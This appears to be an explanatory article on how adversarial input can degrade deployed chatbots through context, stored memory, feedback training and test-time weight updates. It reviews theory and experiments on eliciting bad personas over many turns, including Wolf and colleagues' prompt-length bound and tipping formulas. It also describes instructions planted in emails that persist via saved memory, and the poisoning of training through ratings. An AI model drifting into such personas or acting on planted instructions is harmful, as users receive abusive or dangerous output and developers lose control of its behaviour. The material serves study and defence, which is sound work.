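# How repeated adversarial input can change a deployed chatbot: context, stored memory and training on feedback

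## Where a chatbot can keep what users tell it

A chatbot such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini is a service that runs a large language model, a program that takes in text and produces a continuation of it. Many millions of people use the same few models, and some try to make a model insult people, state falsehoods or give help that its developer wanted it to refuse. Adversarial input is the usual name for messages or ratings meant to make a model behave worse than its developer intends. How much harm such input can do, to whom and for how long, depends largely on where the service keeps a trace of it.

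People tend to assume that the model itself retains what they tell a chatbot, much as a person remembers a remark. The software developer Willison (2024), in *Training is not the same as chatting*, reports hearing from people who had wasted weeks pasting information into ChatGPT in the hope of training a better bot. Chatbots add to the confusion because they often confidently state that they are learning systems, as Riemer and Peter (2025) point out in *AI doesn’t really ‘learn’*.

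### Weights and training

A language model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, and code that does arithmetic with them. The code splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and uses the weights and the tokens so far to compute a probability for every possible next token. It draws one, adds it to the text and repeats the process until the reply is complete. The draw is partly random, so the same question can get different answers, as OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* explains.

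Training sets the weights. OpenAI's example is the unfinished sentence "Instead of turning left, she turned", which a model early in its training completes more or less at random. The training software compares the model's probabilities with the word that really came next and works out, for each weight, whether a slight increase would make that word more or less likely. Then it moves every weight a little in the helpful direction. Write θ for the weights, L for the error (minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the right word) and η for a small step size. One gradient step is then

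θ_new = θ_old − η ∇L(θ_old)

where ∇L, the gradient, lists how fast the error rises as each weight rises. A developer repeats this over an enormous quantity of text. Each such step is a weight update, and its effect lasts until somebody replaces the weights or a later step changes them again.

A model uses the same weights for every reply, so a training step that makes one sentence more likely also changes the probability of many others. This side effect is usually small, but it can build up. *Continual Learning in Transition* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of how models keep changing after their initial training, cites experiments in which training a model on one new task after another eroded its general ability, its instruction-following and the safe behaviour that earlier training had produced.

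A model that can only continue text makes a poor assistant. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives the example of Llama 3.1 405B Base, which completes a sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006 with George W. Bush, then continues with the governor of Florida, federal grants and stray fragments of web pages. Tülu 3 405B, a model with further training, gives the name and the dates in office and stops. This further training is called post-training, and Lambert divides it into three kinds. Instruction tuning trains the model on good examples of questions with their answers. Preference training makes replies that people rated well more likely and replies they rated badly less likely. The third kind, a newer form of reinforcement learning, rewards answers that a program can check.

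Preference training matters most here because it adjusts a model's weights according to people's opinions. In the classic method, people compare replies to the same question, and the developer trains a second model, the reward model, to predict their judgements as a score. The main model then writes many replies, and the training software adjusts its weights to make high-scoring replies more probable. Lambert describes the score as "at best a proxy objective". It stands in for the quality of a reply and can be no better than the ratings behind it, which becomes a practical concern when members of the public do the rating.

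When training ends, the developer saves the weights in a file called a checkpoint and copies it to the servers that answer users. Jason Clinton, an Anthropic engineer quoted by Willison, said of Claude in 2024 that tens of thousands of identical servers loaded the same file, and that the "model file never changes and is immutable once loaded".

### What happens when a model replies

A model with fixed weights keeps nothing between turns of a conversation, so the service has to send it the whole conversation each time. OpenAI's programming guide *Conversation state* describes each request as "independent and stateless". In its example, a knock-knock joke, the programmer's software sends the first two lines along with the third to get an answer. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API* says Claude's API works the same way by default, and adds that a programmer can write the earlier replies attributed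 to Claude. The model has no record of its own to compare them with, so it continues the transcript it receives.

A chatbot's context is everything the model receives as input: the developer's instructions, the conversation so far, and any documents or notes that the service adds. In *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?*, Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues (2026) write a model's behaviour as π_θ(· | c), meaning the probabilities of its possible outputs given weights θ and context c. Even when θ is fixed, changes in c can make the model appear to learn. If a user corrects a chatbot's arithmetic on the second turn, it will probably still respect the correction on the twentieth, because the correction is still in the context. Researchers call this in-context learning.

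Text in the context alone can substantially change a model's behavior. Mirtaheri and colleagues gave Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, 109 tasks in four environments, including a code repository and a database, and placed transcripts of its earlier attempts in its context along with the results. Under the best rule for choosing transcripts, average success rose from 28.8% to 49.4% with no change to the model's weights. Adding weight updates raised it only to 51.6%. The conditions were cooperative, so these figures do not show how often attacks would succeed, but hostile text reaches the model by the same route.

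OpenAI and Anthropic can also store the transcript on their own servers, so that the programmer sends only the newest message. This doesn't change the reply, since the earlier text is still part of the input, and OpenAI bills for all of it with every new reply. The context window limits how much text fits. For the 2024 version of GPT-4o that OpenAI uses as its example, the window is 128,000 tokens, or about 96,000 words by Willison's rule of three-quarters of a word per token. When a chat outgrows the window, details from the beginning drop out and no longer influence the chatbot's replies.

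### Four places that can hold a change

Xu, Dai and Zhang (2026), in *Contextual Agentic Memory is a Memo, Not True Memory*, divide every technique for changing what a model writes into those that alter its context and those that alter its weights. They distinguish the two groups by persistence, comparing the first to a diary, which helps only if a person opens it at the right page, and the second to a lesson the person has learned and carries everywhere. Dividing each group again helps show what a hostile user could achieve. Text can sit in one conversation or in notes that the service saves, and the developer can update weights in a later round of training or while the model is in use.

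| Where the change sits | Whom it affects | How long it lasts | How to undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context of one conversation | The people in that conversation | Until the conversation ends or the text drops out of the window | Start a new chat |
| Stored memory | The user whose notes they are | Through later conversations, until someone deletes or rewrites the note | Delete the note and the material it came from |
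| Later training on chats and ratings | Everyone who uses the new checkpoint | Until the developer replaces the weights or trains them again | The developer restores an older checkpoint or retrains |
| Weight updates during use | Whoever shares the updated weights | One input, one session or a whole deployment, depending on the design | Discard the update and return to the original weights |

With stored memory, the system writes a short note during a chat, such as a name or a preference, and the service adds it to the context of later chats. Willison calls this "a relatively simple prompting trick". The note is stored outside the model's weights. According to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, deleting a chat does not necessarily delete a memory that came from it, so a user who wants the information gone has to remove the memory, the original chat and any other source that contains it.

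Those sources can include files and, where the user has connected them, apps such as Gmail. An email can come from a stranger, which weakens the table's assumption that a user's memory holds only what the user put there. Xu and colleagues describe, in general terms, how an instruction planted in untrusted material can influence later sessions, rather than vanishing with the current one, if a system automatically saves notes from that material. This can happen only where untrusted text can lead directly to a saved note. The victim is the owner of the notes, who may have typed nothing hostile.

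Later training on users' conversations can spread damage from one account to everyone who uses the chatbot. OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* confirms that the company trains on conversations from ChatGPT users who have not opted out. Such training can change a deployed model within hours. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes a cycle of about five hours at the coding tool Cursor. Cursor's software collects billions of tokens from users' interactions with the current checkpoint of Composer, its coding model, and turns users' reactions into reward signals. The team then adjusts all the weights, tests the new checkpoint and releases it if the tests show no significant regression.

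Even at that speed there is a test between the update and the public. A model that updates its weights during use, which researchers call test-time learning, may have no such gate. *Adaptation or Poisoning?*, a paper on the security of the technique, sets out a simple version. *Adaptation or Poisoning?* (2026) leaves the main weights θ alone and adds an adapter φ, a small set of extra weights that starts each session at zero. At turn t the model first answers the user's message q_t using the conversation so far and the adapter as it stood after the previous turn, φ_{t−1}. Then the system trains the adapter on the message:

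φ_t = U(φ_{t−1}, q_t)

Here U is the training step. It uses only the user's message, not the model's reply, so the sequence of messages determines how the adapter changes. Each message is added to the context and used as training data, so a user who chooses the messages also chooses the training data throughout the session.

Other designs keep the update for a shorter or longer time. In-place TTT, one of eight methods compared in *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026), changes the weights for each input and resets them before the next. Mirtaheri and colleagues keep their adapter through a series of tasks in one environment, while the base model stays unchanged for other deployments. Knowing that weights changed is therefore not enough to tell how long the change lasts or how many people it affects. An adapter that the system discards after one session doesn't last as long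 as a note in stored memory, and it affects no more people.

Developers have reasons to want a model that learns during use. *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context* (2025) presents a model that compresses what it reads into its weights. At a context of 128,000 tokens, it runs 2.7 times faster than a standard design that attends to the full text. But the frontier models behind the large public chatbots do not yet learn during use, according to Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* and Lawfare, a publication on law and security. Praise in a chat therefore leaves their weights unchanged. Transformer considers this fortunate for now, because bad actors could easily turn a model racist if it updated on every piece of feedback. Learning during use would also make safety tests before release less informative, because the model could change after testing. Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's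 *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* describes a hypothetical coding assistant that passes its tests and then, over six months of ordinary learning from users, drifts away from the system that the testers examined.

A user's remark can also move from one place to another. It may become a saved memory, and OpenAI may use both chats and remembered information from personal accounts for training if the account settings allow it. But the service has to take a separate step for each move, and filtering or testing can stop the remark at any step.

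### Three senses of "worse"

A chatbot can get worse by becoming less accurate, less safe or less consistent, and evidence for one of these is not evidence for the others. A less accurate chatbot makes more false statements and fails at more tasks. A less safe one more often produces what its developer meant to prevent, such as abuse or dangerous help. A less consistent one gives more varied answers to the same request, or its answers depend more on things that should not matter, such as the length of the chat.

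A model's accuracy, safety, consistency and usefulness can move in opposite directions. Correct instructions for something dangerous are accurate but unsafe, and a model that refuses every request is perfectly consistent and arguably very safe, but useless. In a milder case, Mirtaheri and colleagues found in their experiment that a model with past attempts in its context succeeded more often but also frequently skipped inspecting and verifying the current task, which a success rate alone would not have shown.

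A model's accuracy can also fall while its weights stay fixed, even when nobody is attacking it. In *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning*, a method called GEPA repeatedly rewrote a model's instructions to suit the task at hand, changing nothing but that text. Performance on financial questions rose by almost 40%, then lost nearly all of that gain after GEPA went on to rewrite the instructions for biology.

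Some variation in a chatbot's replies is normal because the model picks each token partly by chance. One strange reply, or a screenshot of one, therefore cannot show that the model has changed. Testing for a change requires sending the same request many times before and after the suspected change and comparing how often such replies appear.

### A worked example

Suppose that, for some request, a model gives either an acceptable reply A or a bad reply B, and that B comes up 5% of the time. All the figures here are illustrative and describe no real model. It is convenient to work in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the chance of B divided by the chance of A:

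ln(0.05 / 0.95) = −2.94

A language model turns scores into probabilities by exponentiating them. With only two possible replies, A and B, the log-odds of B are the score of B minus the score of A, so influences on the scores can be added up. If the log-odds of B are x, its probability is 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

If a hostile user spends an hour on a conversation that adds 3 to the log-odds of B, they rise from −2.94 to 0.06, and the chance of B rises from 5% to about 51%. When the user opens a new chat, the added text is gone and the chance is 5% again, as it was for everybody else throughout.

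Suppose instead that the user's chats and ratings are used in training, and that the resulting weight update adds 0.5. The chance of B rises from 5% to about 8%, far less than the 51% reached in the hostile conversation, but the increase applies to every user in every new chat. If a million people make the request once each, the model gives about 80,000 bad replies instead of 50,000. Five more updates of the same size would raise the chance to roughly 12%, 19%, 28%, 39% and finally 51%, the level the hostile conversation reached for one person. The two effects also combine, so the same hostile conversation after a single update would raise the chance of B to about 64%.

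The same arithmetic applies to the other two places. If a saved note adds 1 to the log-odds of reply B, the chatbot would give that reply about 12% of the time in the user's later chats, until the user deletes the note. An adapter that adds another 0.5 with each message would raise the rate from 5% to 51% after six messages, and the rate would return to 5% when the system discards the adapter.

Real influences will be less regular than those in the toy model. A sixth update may do much less than the first, other people's ratings may push the opposite way, and a developer who tests each checkpoint may stop at the second. In the toy model, replies can also get worse in one sense while improving in another. When the probability of B is 51%, the replies are about as inconsistent as they can be. Adding another 2.9 to the log-odds would raise that probability to 95%, making the replies far worse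 but much more consistent.

A user who sees B half the time cannot tell from inside one chat which of the four places is responsible. Starting a new chat with memory switched off removes the conversation and the saved notes. If B still appears 51% of the time there, and on a stranger's account too, the cause is shared between users. It is either the weights or the developer's standing instructions, which go into everyone's context. Small shifts are much harder to detect. Distinguishing a rate of 8% from 5%, at the usual 5% significance level and 80% power, takes roughly a thousand replies from each version of the model. Almost no individual user could therefore detect the first weight update in this example, even with its 30,000 extra bad replies.

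## Theory: how far a conversation can move a model whose weights are fixed

In the worked example above, an hour of hostile conversation added an illustrative 3 to the log-odds of a bad reply. Theories of in-context learning are attempts to explain why conversation has this effect and how the effect grows as the conversation gets longer. They all predict that text alone can change a model's behavior a lot, but they differ on whether the change is gradual or sudden and whether it eventually stops.

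### Inferring what kind of text this is

*An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2021) discusses how GPT-3, an early large language model from OpenAI, continues a list. If the context reads "Albert Einstein was German", "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian" and then "Marie Curie was", GPT-3 gives "Polish" the highest probability, although ordinary documents rarely contain such lists. The paper attributes this to training on coherent documents. A biography tends to move from a name to a nationality to an occupation, so a model can predict the next word well only if it infers from the opening that the text is a biography. The model uses the same ability to infer the pattern in the list.

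In the mathematics, every document has a hidden type, which Xie and colleagues call a concept. The probability of a reply is an average over concepts, weighted by how well each fits the context:

p(reply | context) = Σ p(reply | concept, context) × p(concept | context)

As evidence for one concept builds up, its weight approaches 1 and the weights of the others approach 0. This is Bayesian inference, the standard rule for revising probabilities given new evidence. The idea is that a model trained to predict text ends up behaving as if it followed this rule, even though nobody programs the rule into it.

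For a chatbot, the concepts that matter are transcripts in which the assistant behaves well and transcripts in which it behaves badly, or has a "bad persona". By Bayes' rule, each turn multiplies the odds of the bad persona by the probability of that turn's text in bad transcripts divided by its probability in good ones. Suppose the odds start at 1 to 1,000 and every turn doubles them. After 5 turns they are 32 to 1,000, a probability of about 3%. After 10 turns they are 1,024 to 1,000, or 51%, and after 15 turns the probability is 97%. Each turn adds the same amount to the log-odds, ln 2 or about 0.69, but the probability rises by 3 percentage points in the first five turns and by 47 in the next five, so a user could easily think that the model had changed suddenly around the eighth turn.

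On this account, hostility alone does not move the model. An insult makes misbehaviour more likely only to the extent that insults are more common in transcripts where the assistant misbehaves, and in plenty of transcripts a patient agent answers a furious customer. The model's own replies also count as evidence. If a user's message doubles the odds of misbehaviour and a polite refusal halves them, the odds return to where they started, whereas a bad reply makes another more likely.

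Xie and colleagues proved that, under strong conditions, a model given enough examples infers the right concept. The model must have learned the statistics of its training text exactly, and that text must come from hidden Markov models, which are random processes much simpler than human writing. The concept must also have occurred in training, and each example must carry enough signal to outweigh the unfamiliar format of a list of examples. Later analyses drop some of these conditions. One of them, covered in the survey *The Mystery of In-Context Learning* (2023), bounds the error at log(N)/τ, where N is the number of components in the mixture and τ is the length of the context.

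To test the idea, Xie and colleagues generated 1,000 artificial documents (about 10 million tokens) from five concepts and trained small models on them. Accuracy rose with the number and length of the examples in the context. A model trained on a single concept gained nothing from examples, and models failed on concepts absent from training. Reordering the same four examples changed accuracy by 10 to 40 percentage points, whereas a simple tally of evidence would not depend on order.

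### A theorem about long prompts

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, used the same picture to prove a limit on safety training. They split the probabilities that a trained model gives to text into two components:

P = αP₋ + (1 − α)P₊

Here P₋ is the ill-behaved component, P₊ is the well-behaved component, and α is the weight of P₋ before any input. Each sentence has a behaviour score from −1 to +1, and the model's behaviour is the expected score of its next sentence.

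The theorem has three conditions. The weight α must be above zero. The average score of P₋ must stay at or below some negative number γ, whatever the prompt. And the components must remain distinguishable, so that each further sentence drawn from P₋ adds, on average, more than β to the log-odds of P₋. Then, for any small number ε, some prompt brings the whole model's average score below γ + ε, and the following number of sentences is enough:

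(1/β) × (ln(1/α) + ln(1/ε) + ln 4)

The proof builds the prompt from text that P₋ would produce. About ln(1/α)/β sentences give the two components equal weight, and the remaining terms count the extra sentences needed to make the good component's share negligible. The worked example fits this pattern with β = ln 2, since ln(1,000)/ln 2 is about 10 turns.

Safety training gives limited protection because the number of turns needed grows only logarithmically as the bad persona becomes rarer. If training made the persona in the example a thousand times rarer, lowering its odds to 1 to a million, the even point would move only from turn 10 to turn 20. Generating n replies and choosing the best-behaved adds only ln(n)/β sentences to the length that suffices. A protective instruction at the start of the context helps more, because the sufficient length grows in proportion to the length of the instruction.

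Wolf and colleagues also proved a version for conversations, where the model's well-behaved replies counteract the user's prompts. They estimate that the user may need to add between one and a half and three sentences for each sentence the model writes. An attacker who spreads the attempt over several messages may therefore need more text in total than one who puts everything into a single message. These lengths are all sufficient, but shorter prompts may work too.

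### Whether real models meet the conditions

The theorem requires more than a non-zero probability of the behaviour, though people often summarise it as saying that a long enough prompt can bring out any such behaviour. Nearly every behaviour has a non-zero probability, because a language model gives at least a tiny probability to every possible token. If a model has a 0.001 chance of producing an insult in each sentence, whatever came before, no prompt can raise that chance. Such a model also has no component that insults people constantly. That component would produce k insults in a row with certainty, while the whole model does so with probability 0.001^k. The component's weight α could therefore be at most 0.001^k for every k, so it must be zero.

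The theorem therefore covers behaviour that forms a persistent character, not isolated slips. Experiments are needed to find out whether a given chatbot contains such a character. Wolf and colleagues used Llama 2 13B chat, an open model Meta released in 2023. They could not extract a bad component from it, so they trained a copy to behave badly and used that instead. Text sampled from the copy shifted the original towards the copy's behaviour, and they estimated that it reached the even point after about three sentences. A default protective instruction delayed the change by about one sentence.

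Across the behaviours they examined, they estimated that ln(1/α) was between 18 and 30 and β was between 5 and 20. With ε = 0.1, the formula gives prompts of roughly one to seven sentences, which would easily fit in a context window.

This shows that the mechanism can operate in a real chat model, but not that the model consists of two such components. The copy has different weights from the original. The tests covered disagreeableness and hostility to immigration, so the short lengths may not carry over to other behaviours, such as giving dangerous technical help. No experiment can check what P₋ would do after every possible prompt. The theorem also covers only the model, so a service that screens messages with a separate program, or ends long chats, may be safer than its model. Wolf and colleagues note that limits on prompt length could in theory act as a guardrail.

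Wolf and colleagues' estimate of β was five times larger for the chat model than for the base model, which complicates the case for safety training. They conjecture that preference training makes bad behaviour rarer but also more sharply distinct from good behaviour, so that each sentence of bad text does more to elicit it.

### Context as a temporary change of weights

A second account of in-context learning looks at the arithmetic inside the model. Nearly all large language models are transformers, which pass each token through a stack of blocks. In each block an attention layer mixes in information from earlier tokens, and then a small network multiplies the result by a weight matrix W and processes it further. Write A(x) for the attention layer's output when it receives the current token x alone, and A(C, x) for its output when it also receives the context C. Dherin, Munn and colleagues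 (2025), in *Learning without training*, proved that deleting the context and replacing W by W + ΔW leaves the block's output for that token unchanged, if

ΔW = W(A(C, x) − A(x)) A(x)ᵀ / ‖A(x)‖²

Multiplying ΔW by A(x) gives W(A(C, x) − A(x)), which is exactly the contribution lost when the context was removed. ΔW has rank one, meaning that it is a single column times a single row. It changes what W does to inputs that point along A(x) but not what W does to inputs at right angles to A(x).

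For example, suppose W doubles the first of two numbers and quadruples the second. Without the context, the attention output is (1, 0), which W turns into (2, 0). With the context, it is (1, 0.5), which W turns into (2, 2). The formula gives a ΔW that adds twice the first input to the second output, so W + ΔW turns the context-free (1, 0) into (2, 2). W + ΔW still turns (0, 1) into (0, 4).

The computer never calculates ΔW when it runs the model, so this differs from the real weight updates that some systems make to an adapter. But the formula shows that a hostile context can make fixed weights act like altered ones within a single chat, so knowing that the weights are fixed offers little reassurance there.

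The identity itself is sound. Dherin and colleagues found that the two calculations differed by about a millionth in a ten-layer transformer trained to fit straight-line relationships (linear regression). Innocenti (2025), in *In-Context Learning Demystified?*, noted that the work did not cover multiple blocks or the generation of more than one token at a time. *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (2025) extends the result to other positions in the text, and a later version of the original paper covers stacks of blocks.

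Some researchers go further and suggest that in-context learning is a kind of training. In *What Learning Algorithm Is In-Context Learning?*, Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues used linear regression to investigate whether transformers run standard learning algorithms internally. Dherin and colleagues add the context one token at a time and show that the resulting series of ΔWs has the form of gradient descent, the step-by-step method used in ordinary training. If in-context learning and training were the same, a hostile conversation would be equivalent to training the model on hostile text.

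But any series of additions to a matrix can be written as gradient steps on some suitably chosen error, as Dherin and colleagues acknowledge. Their identity also holds for a network with random weights, which learns nothing from its context, so it cannot by itself explain learning. They get an exact match with one step of ordinary gradient descent, but only with simplified attention and hand-picked weights. That proves a transformer could learn this way, but leaves open whether a trained language model does. A single step over all the examples would also give the same result in any order, whereas order mattered a great deal in Xie and colleagues' small models.

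ΔW also depends on the current token, so the context corresponds to a slightly different change for each token the model processes. A real weight update is one change that applies to every later input, and this difference matters for lasting harm. Dherin and colleagues could approximate the context with a single fixed "thought patch", but they tested this only on a one-layer model doing regression. They also found that real fine-tuning and the implicit updates reduced error on regression problems in similar ways and pointed in similar directions, which supports the training view. Comparable results from a large chatbot would be much stronger evidence.

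In their experiments on models with attention, each additional example changed ΔW by less than the one before, and the changes shrank towards zero. The same may happen in long contexts, because attention takes a weighted average, and one more item usually shifts an average less when it already contains many.

### Predictions of a sudden change

Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, turned the Bayesian account into a curve that they could fit to data. They filled the context with up to 128 exchanges in which the assistant answered yes or no as a particular persona would, then measured the probability that the model would answer the next question in character. Three of the five personas were psychopathic, Machiavellian and narcissistic, and the other two held forms of moral nihilism. In slightly simplified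 notation, their equation is

log-odds of the persona = b + gN^p + am

where N is the number of exchanges and b the starting log-odds. The exponent p is below 1, so each exchange counts for less than the one before. The last term represents activation steering, in which researchers add a chosen vector to the model's internal values with strength m.

They fitted a, b, g and p to the average answers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open chat model. Predicted and measured probabilities had a correlation of 0.98 for steering strengths left out of the fit. The equation also predicted how many exchanges would bring the persona's probability to 50%, with a correlation of 0.97. As in the doubling example, the probability stays low, then climbs steeply, then flattens near its maximum. Near the steep part, a few more exchanges or a little more steering can change most of the answers.

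The exponent matters for defence because it strongly affects how long lower starting odds delay the persona. Suppose, for illustration, that p is one half and that the persona again starts at 1 to 1,000 and reaches even odds at turn 10. Starting it at 1 to a million would then delay even odds to turn 40, compared with turn 20 under steady doubling. Wolf and colleagues allow for this kind of weakening in an appendix, where β falls as the prompt grows.

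The fit is impressive, but it covers a narrow situation. Bigelow and colleagues wrote the assistant's side of every exchange, always in character, so the model had no chance to lower the odds again by refusing. Their curve describes averages better than individual answers. They also tested Qwen-2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B, which are similar in size, and left larger models to future work. In another task they scrambled the labels "positive", "neutral" and "negative", and Llama learned the new meanings from examples. This suggests that context can do more in a large model than select a familiar concept, which was the limit Xie and colleagues found in their tiny models.

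In October 2026, the news agency Europa Press reported on a different prediction of sudden change, a formula for when chatbots go wrong that physicists at George Washington University had published in the journal *Patterns* (*Una sencilla fórmula matemática predice cuándo los chatbots de IA se descontrolarán*, 2026). Johnson and Huo (2026) had set out what appears to be the same formula in a February preprint, *Competition for attention predicts good-to-bad tipping in AI*.

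Johnson and Huo reduce the model to a single attention head, one of the many units that make up its attention layers. They represent each kind of content as a vector: B for good output ("the Earth is round"), D for bad output ("the Earth is flat") and P₁, P₂ and so on for the items already in the conversation. The dot product of two vectors, such as B·D, measures how strongly they align. At each step the head forms a weighted average of everything so far, and whichever of B and D aligns better with that average comes next. The number of good outputs before the first bad one is then

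n* = Σ (Pᵢ·B − Pᵢ·D) exp(Pᵢ·B/T) / [(B·D − B·B) exp(B·B/T)]

rounded up, where T is a constant set by the model's design. The top line measures the lead that the conversation gives to good output. The bottom line measures how much of that lead each good output uses up.

With the vectors from the paper's illustration and T set to 1, a conversation of two neutral items tips after two good outputs. If the user adds two items that lean towards D, it tips after one good output, and if the two added items lean the other way, it tips after four. A user can therefore hasten or delay the change by choosing what to put in the context.

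In delayed tipping, the model's good replies lead to the bad one, whereas in Wolf and colleagues' theorem for conversations they protect the model. This happens because good replies accumulate in the context and B·D is larger than B·B, which is possible only if D is longer than B. If the two vectors had equal length, B·D could never exceed B·B, and a model that began with good replies would keep giving them.

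Johnson and Huo tested the formula on six models with 124 million to 410 million weights, including GPT-2 from 2019. None had been trained as a chat assistant. The formula was right in 16 of 18 combinations of model and prompt. Always guessing that the model would go wrong immediately was right in 13, so the formula's advantage rests on three cases, and few of the 18 tested a delayed change. Both errors involved negation, where the vector for "The Earth is not flat" lies close to the one for "The Earth is flat".

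The published version may rest on more data. *Созданная учеными формула ловит момент, когда ИИ начинает давать сомнительные ответы* (2026), in the Russian newspaper Российская газета, reports seven models from three companies and 18 correct predictions out of 19.

For large chatbots the evidence is indirect. Johnson and Huo cite a study in which 53% of 1,200 ChatGPT-4o responses to risky prompts contained harmful content, and argue that its patterns match their formula. But they could not inspect that model's vectors, and other mechanisms could produce the same patterns. The derivation in *When AI output tips to bad but nobody notices* (2026) is also heavily simplified, with one attention head, no learned projection matrices and a rule that always picks the top-scoring token. In *Many-body Tipping Dynamics of ChatGPT-like AIs* (2026), tipping comes later as the number of layers increases.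 Large models have many more layers than the ones tested, so the formula is not yet usable as an alarm for a public chatbot.

### Predictions of levelling off

Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025) argue in *Drift No More?* that a model's drift from its instructions settles at a stable level, contrary to the common belief that it grows with every turn. They model drift as a quantity that random disturbances push around and a restoring force pulls back. They measure it as the divergence between the model's next-token probabilities and those of GPT-4.1, a stronger model, in the same conversation. The divergence is zero when the two agree completely.

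In one task, models had to keep rewriting a passage as exactly three bullet points in a formal academic tone. Over eight turns the user asked for something more conversational, then for a personal anecdote, and so on. The divergence of Llama 3.1 8B and 70B went up and down without a steady climb. Dongre and colleagues then fitted a straight line to the changes:

change in divergence = a + b × current divergence

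If the slope b is negative, high values tend to fall and low values tend to rise. The line crosses zero at −a/b, the supposed resting level. For the 8B model, the reported values are a = 29.2 and b = −1.43, which give a resting level of 20.4. For the 70B model, b is −1.05 and the resting level is 14.8.

These slopes are weak evidence for a restoring force. If the divergence at each turn were an independent random draw around a fixed average, a high draw would usually be followed by a lower one, and the fitted slope would be about −1 even without a restoring force. A gradual pull back toward the average would give a slope between −1 and 0. When the researchers added reminders of the original instructions, the 8B model's slope was −2.44. Taken literally, that means the swings grow by 44% each turn rather than shrink. Eight turns give only seven changes to fit, so the slopes are probably imprecise.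 The data do show that, under mild pressure, divergence did not keep accumulating over a short conversation.

The reminders lowered the estimated level from 20.4 to 17.6 for the 8B model but raised it from 14.8 to 15.7 for the 70B model. They worked better in a second set of tests, where Llama and Qwen models played customers of a shop or an airline. Reminders at turns 4 and 7 cut average divergence by 6% to 12%, and another model's ratings of the replies rose by about half a point or more on a five-point scale.

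None of the users in these experiments was trying to make a model abusive or dangerous. A flat line over eight mild turns could be a stable level or the early part of the S-shaped curve that Bigelow and colleagues describe. The table below compares three rules for how the odds of a bad persona change during a conversation, all starting at 1 to 1,000. Under the first, the odds double every turn. Under the second, evidence grows with the square root of the number of turns, scaled to reach even odds at turn 10. Under the third, the log-odds move a fifth of the way back to their starting value each turn before the odds double, as might happen if the model's own good replies kept pulling it back.

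| Turns | Steady doubling | Weakening evidence | Doubling with a pull back |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3% | 12% | 1% |
| 10 | 51% | 50% | 2% |
| 15 | 97% | 83% | 3% |
| 20 | 99.9% | 95% | 3% |

The first and third rules involve the same pressure from the user. After five turns they differ by only two percentage points, which would take a large number of conversations to detect. After fifteen, one model is almost always bad and the other hardly ever is. An experiment therefore has to let the model write its own replies and run long enough for the difference to become clear.

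## Laboratory tests of many turns with fixed weights

In most laboratory tests of long conversations, one language model plays the user and the model under test writes its own replies. The tested model's weights stay fixed, so its replies can change only because of the context or chance. Different tests measure whether the model still solves tasks correctly, whether it gives up a correct answer under pressure, or whether it loses the character it was trained to have.

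### Tasks that arrive in pieces

A model can lose a lot of accuracy over a conversation even when the user is friendly. Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, took 600 instructions from existing tests and split each into pieces that a user could reveal over several turns. One is a school arithmetic problem about Jay, who wants 60 snowballs, makes 20 an hour and loses 2 to melting every 15 minutes. In the split version, the user first asks how long before Jay is ready, then gives the rate, the target and the melting in later messages. The correct answer is five hours, but a model that answers before the user mentions the melting will give three.

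GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, played the user. It chose which piece of the instruction to reveal next and reworded it to suit the conversation. The conversation ended when the model under test gave a correct answer or the pieces ran out. The experiment tested fifteen models on six kinds of task: Python functions, database queries, commands to other software, arithmetic, captions for tables, and summaries of about twenty documents. Each model attempted each instruction ten times in each condition, for a total of more than 200,000 conversations.

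One single-turn control gave the model the original instruction whole. The other gave it all the pieces as a list in one message, to test whether splitting the instruction lost information. Models given the list did 95.1% as well as with the original. When the same pieces arrived over several turns, they did only 61% as well on average, and every model got worse on every task. For example, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97.8 out of 100 on commands to other software with the original instruction, 98.1 with the list and 36.3 with the pieces spread over turns.

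Laban and colleagues also tested whether the models had lost ability or consistency. They measured ability as a model's score on a good run of an instruction (the 90th percentile of ten runs), and unreliability as the gap between a good run and a bad one (the 10th percentile). Splitting the instruction lowered ability by 16% and raised unreliability by 112%. On average, a good run scored about 50 points higher than a bad run of the same instruction.

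Four of the six tasks have only right and wrong answers, which makes this division less clear. If a model solves a problem in all ten runs when it gets the whole instruction, but in only seven when it gets the pieces, its good run still scores 100 and its bad run now scores 0, so the entire loss counts as unreliability. Still, the result means the models could usually solve the task on some attempts. Making the word choice less random did not restore consistency. With both the user and the model at the least random setting, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini still had a gap of about 30 points between good and bad runs, compared with 3 and 7 points for whole instructions.

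The models often proposed a full answer too early, made assumptions about missing details and then built on their own mistakes. Two reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, did no better than the rest. Their replies were 33% longer on average, and longer replies tended to contain more assumptions.

GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini became much less reliable when the researchers split each of 31 instructions across two turns, but using more turns, up to eight, made little further difference. Translation did not get worse when the user supplied a ten-sentence document two sentences at a time, since each new sentence leaves the earlier translations valid. Performance seems to suffer when new information should change an answer the model has already started to give.

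Recaps recovered part of the loss. On four of the tasks, GPT-4o scored 90.9 with the pieces listed in one message and 59.1 with them spread over turns. Repeating all earlier pieces in every message raised the lower score to 65.3, and a single recap at the end raised it to 76.6. After that final recap, the model had every fact in one message, as in the control, but still scored 14 points lower, so the presence of the earlier conversation reduced its performance. This supports Laban and colleagues' advice that users collect the requirements in one message and start a new chat.

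### Newer models and the cause of the loss

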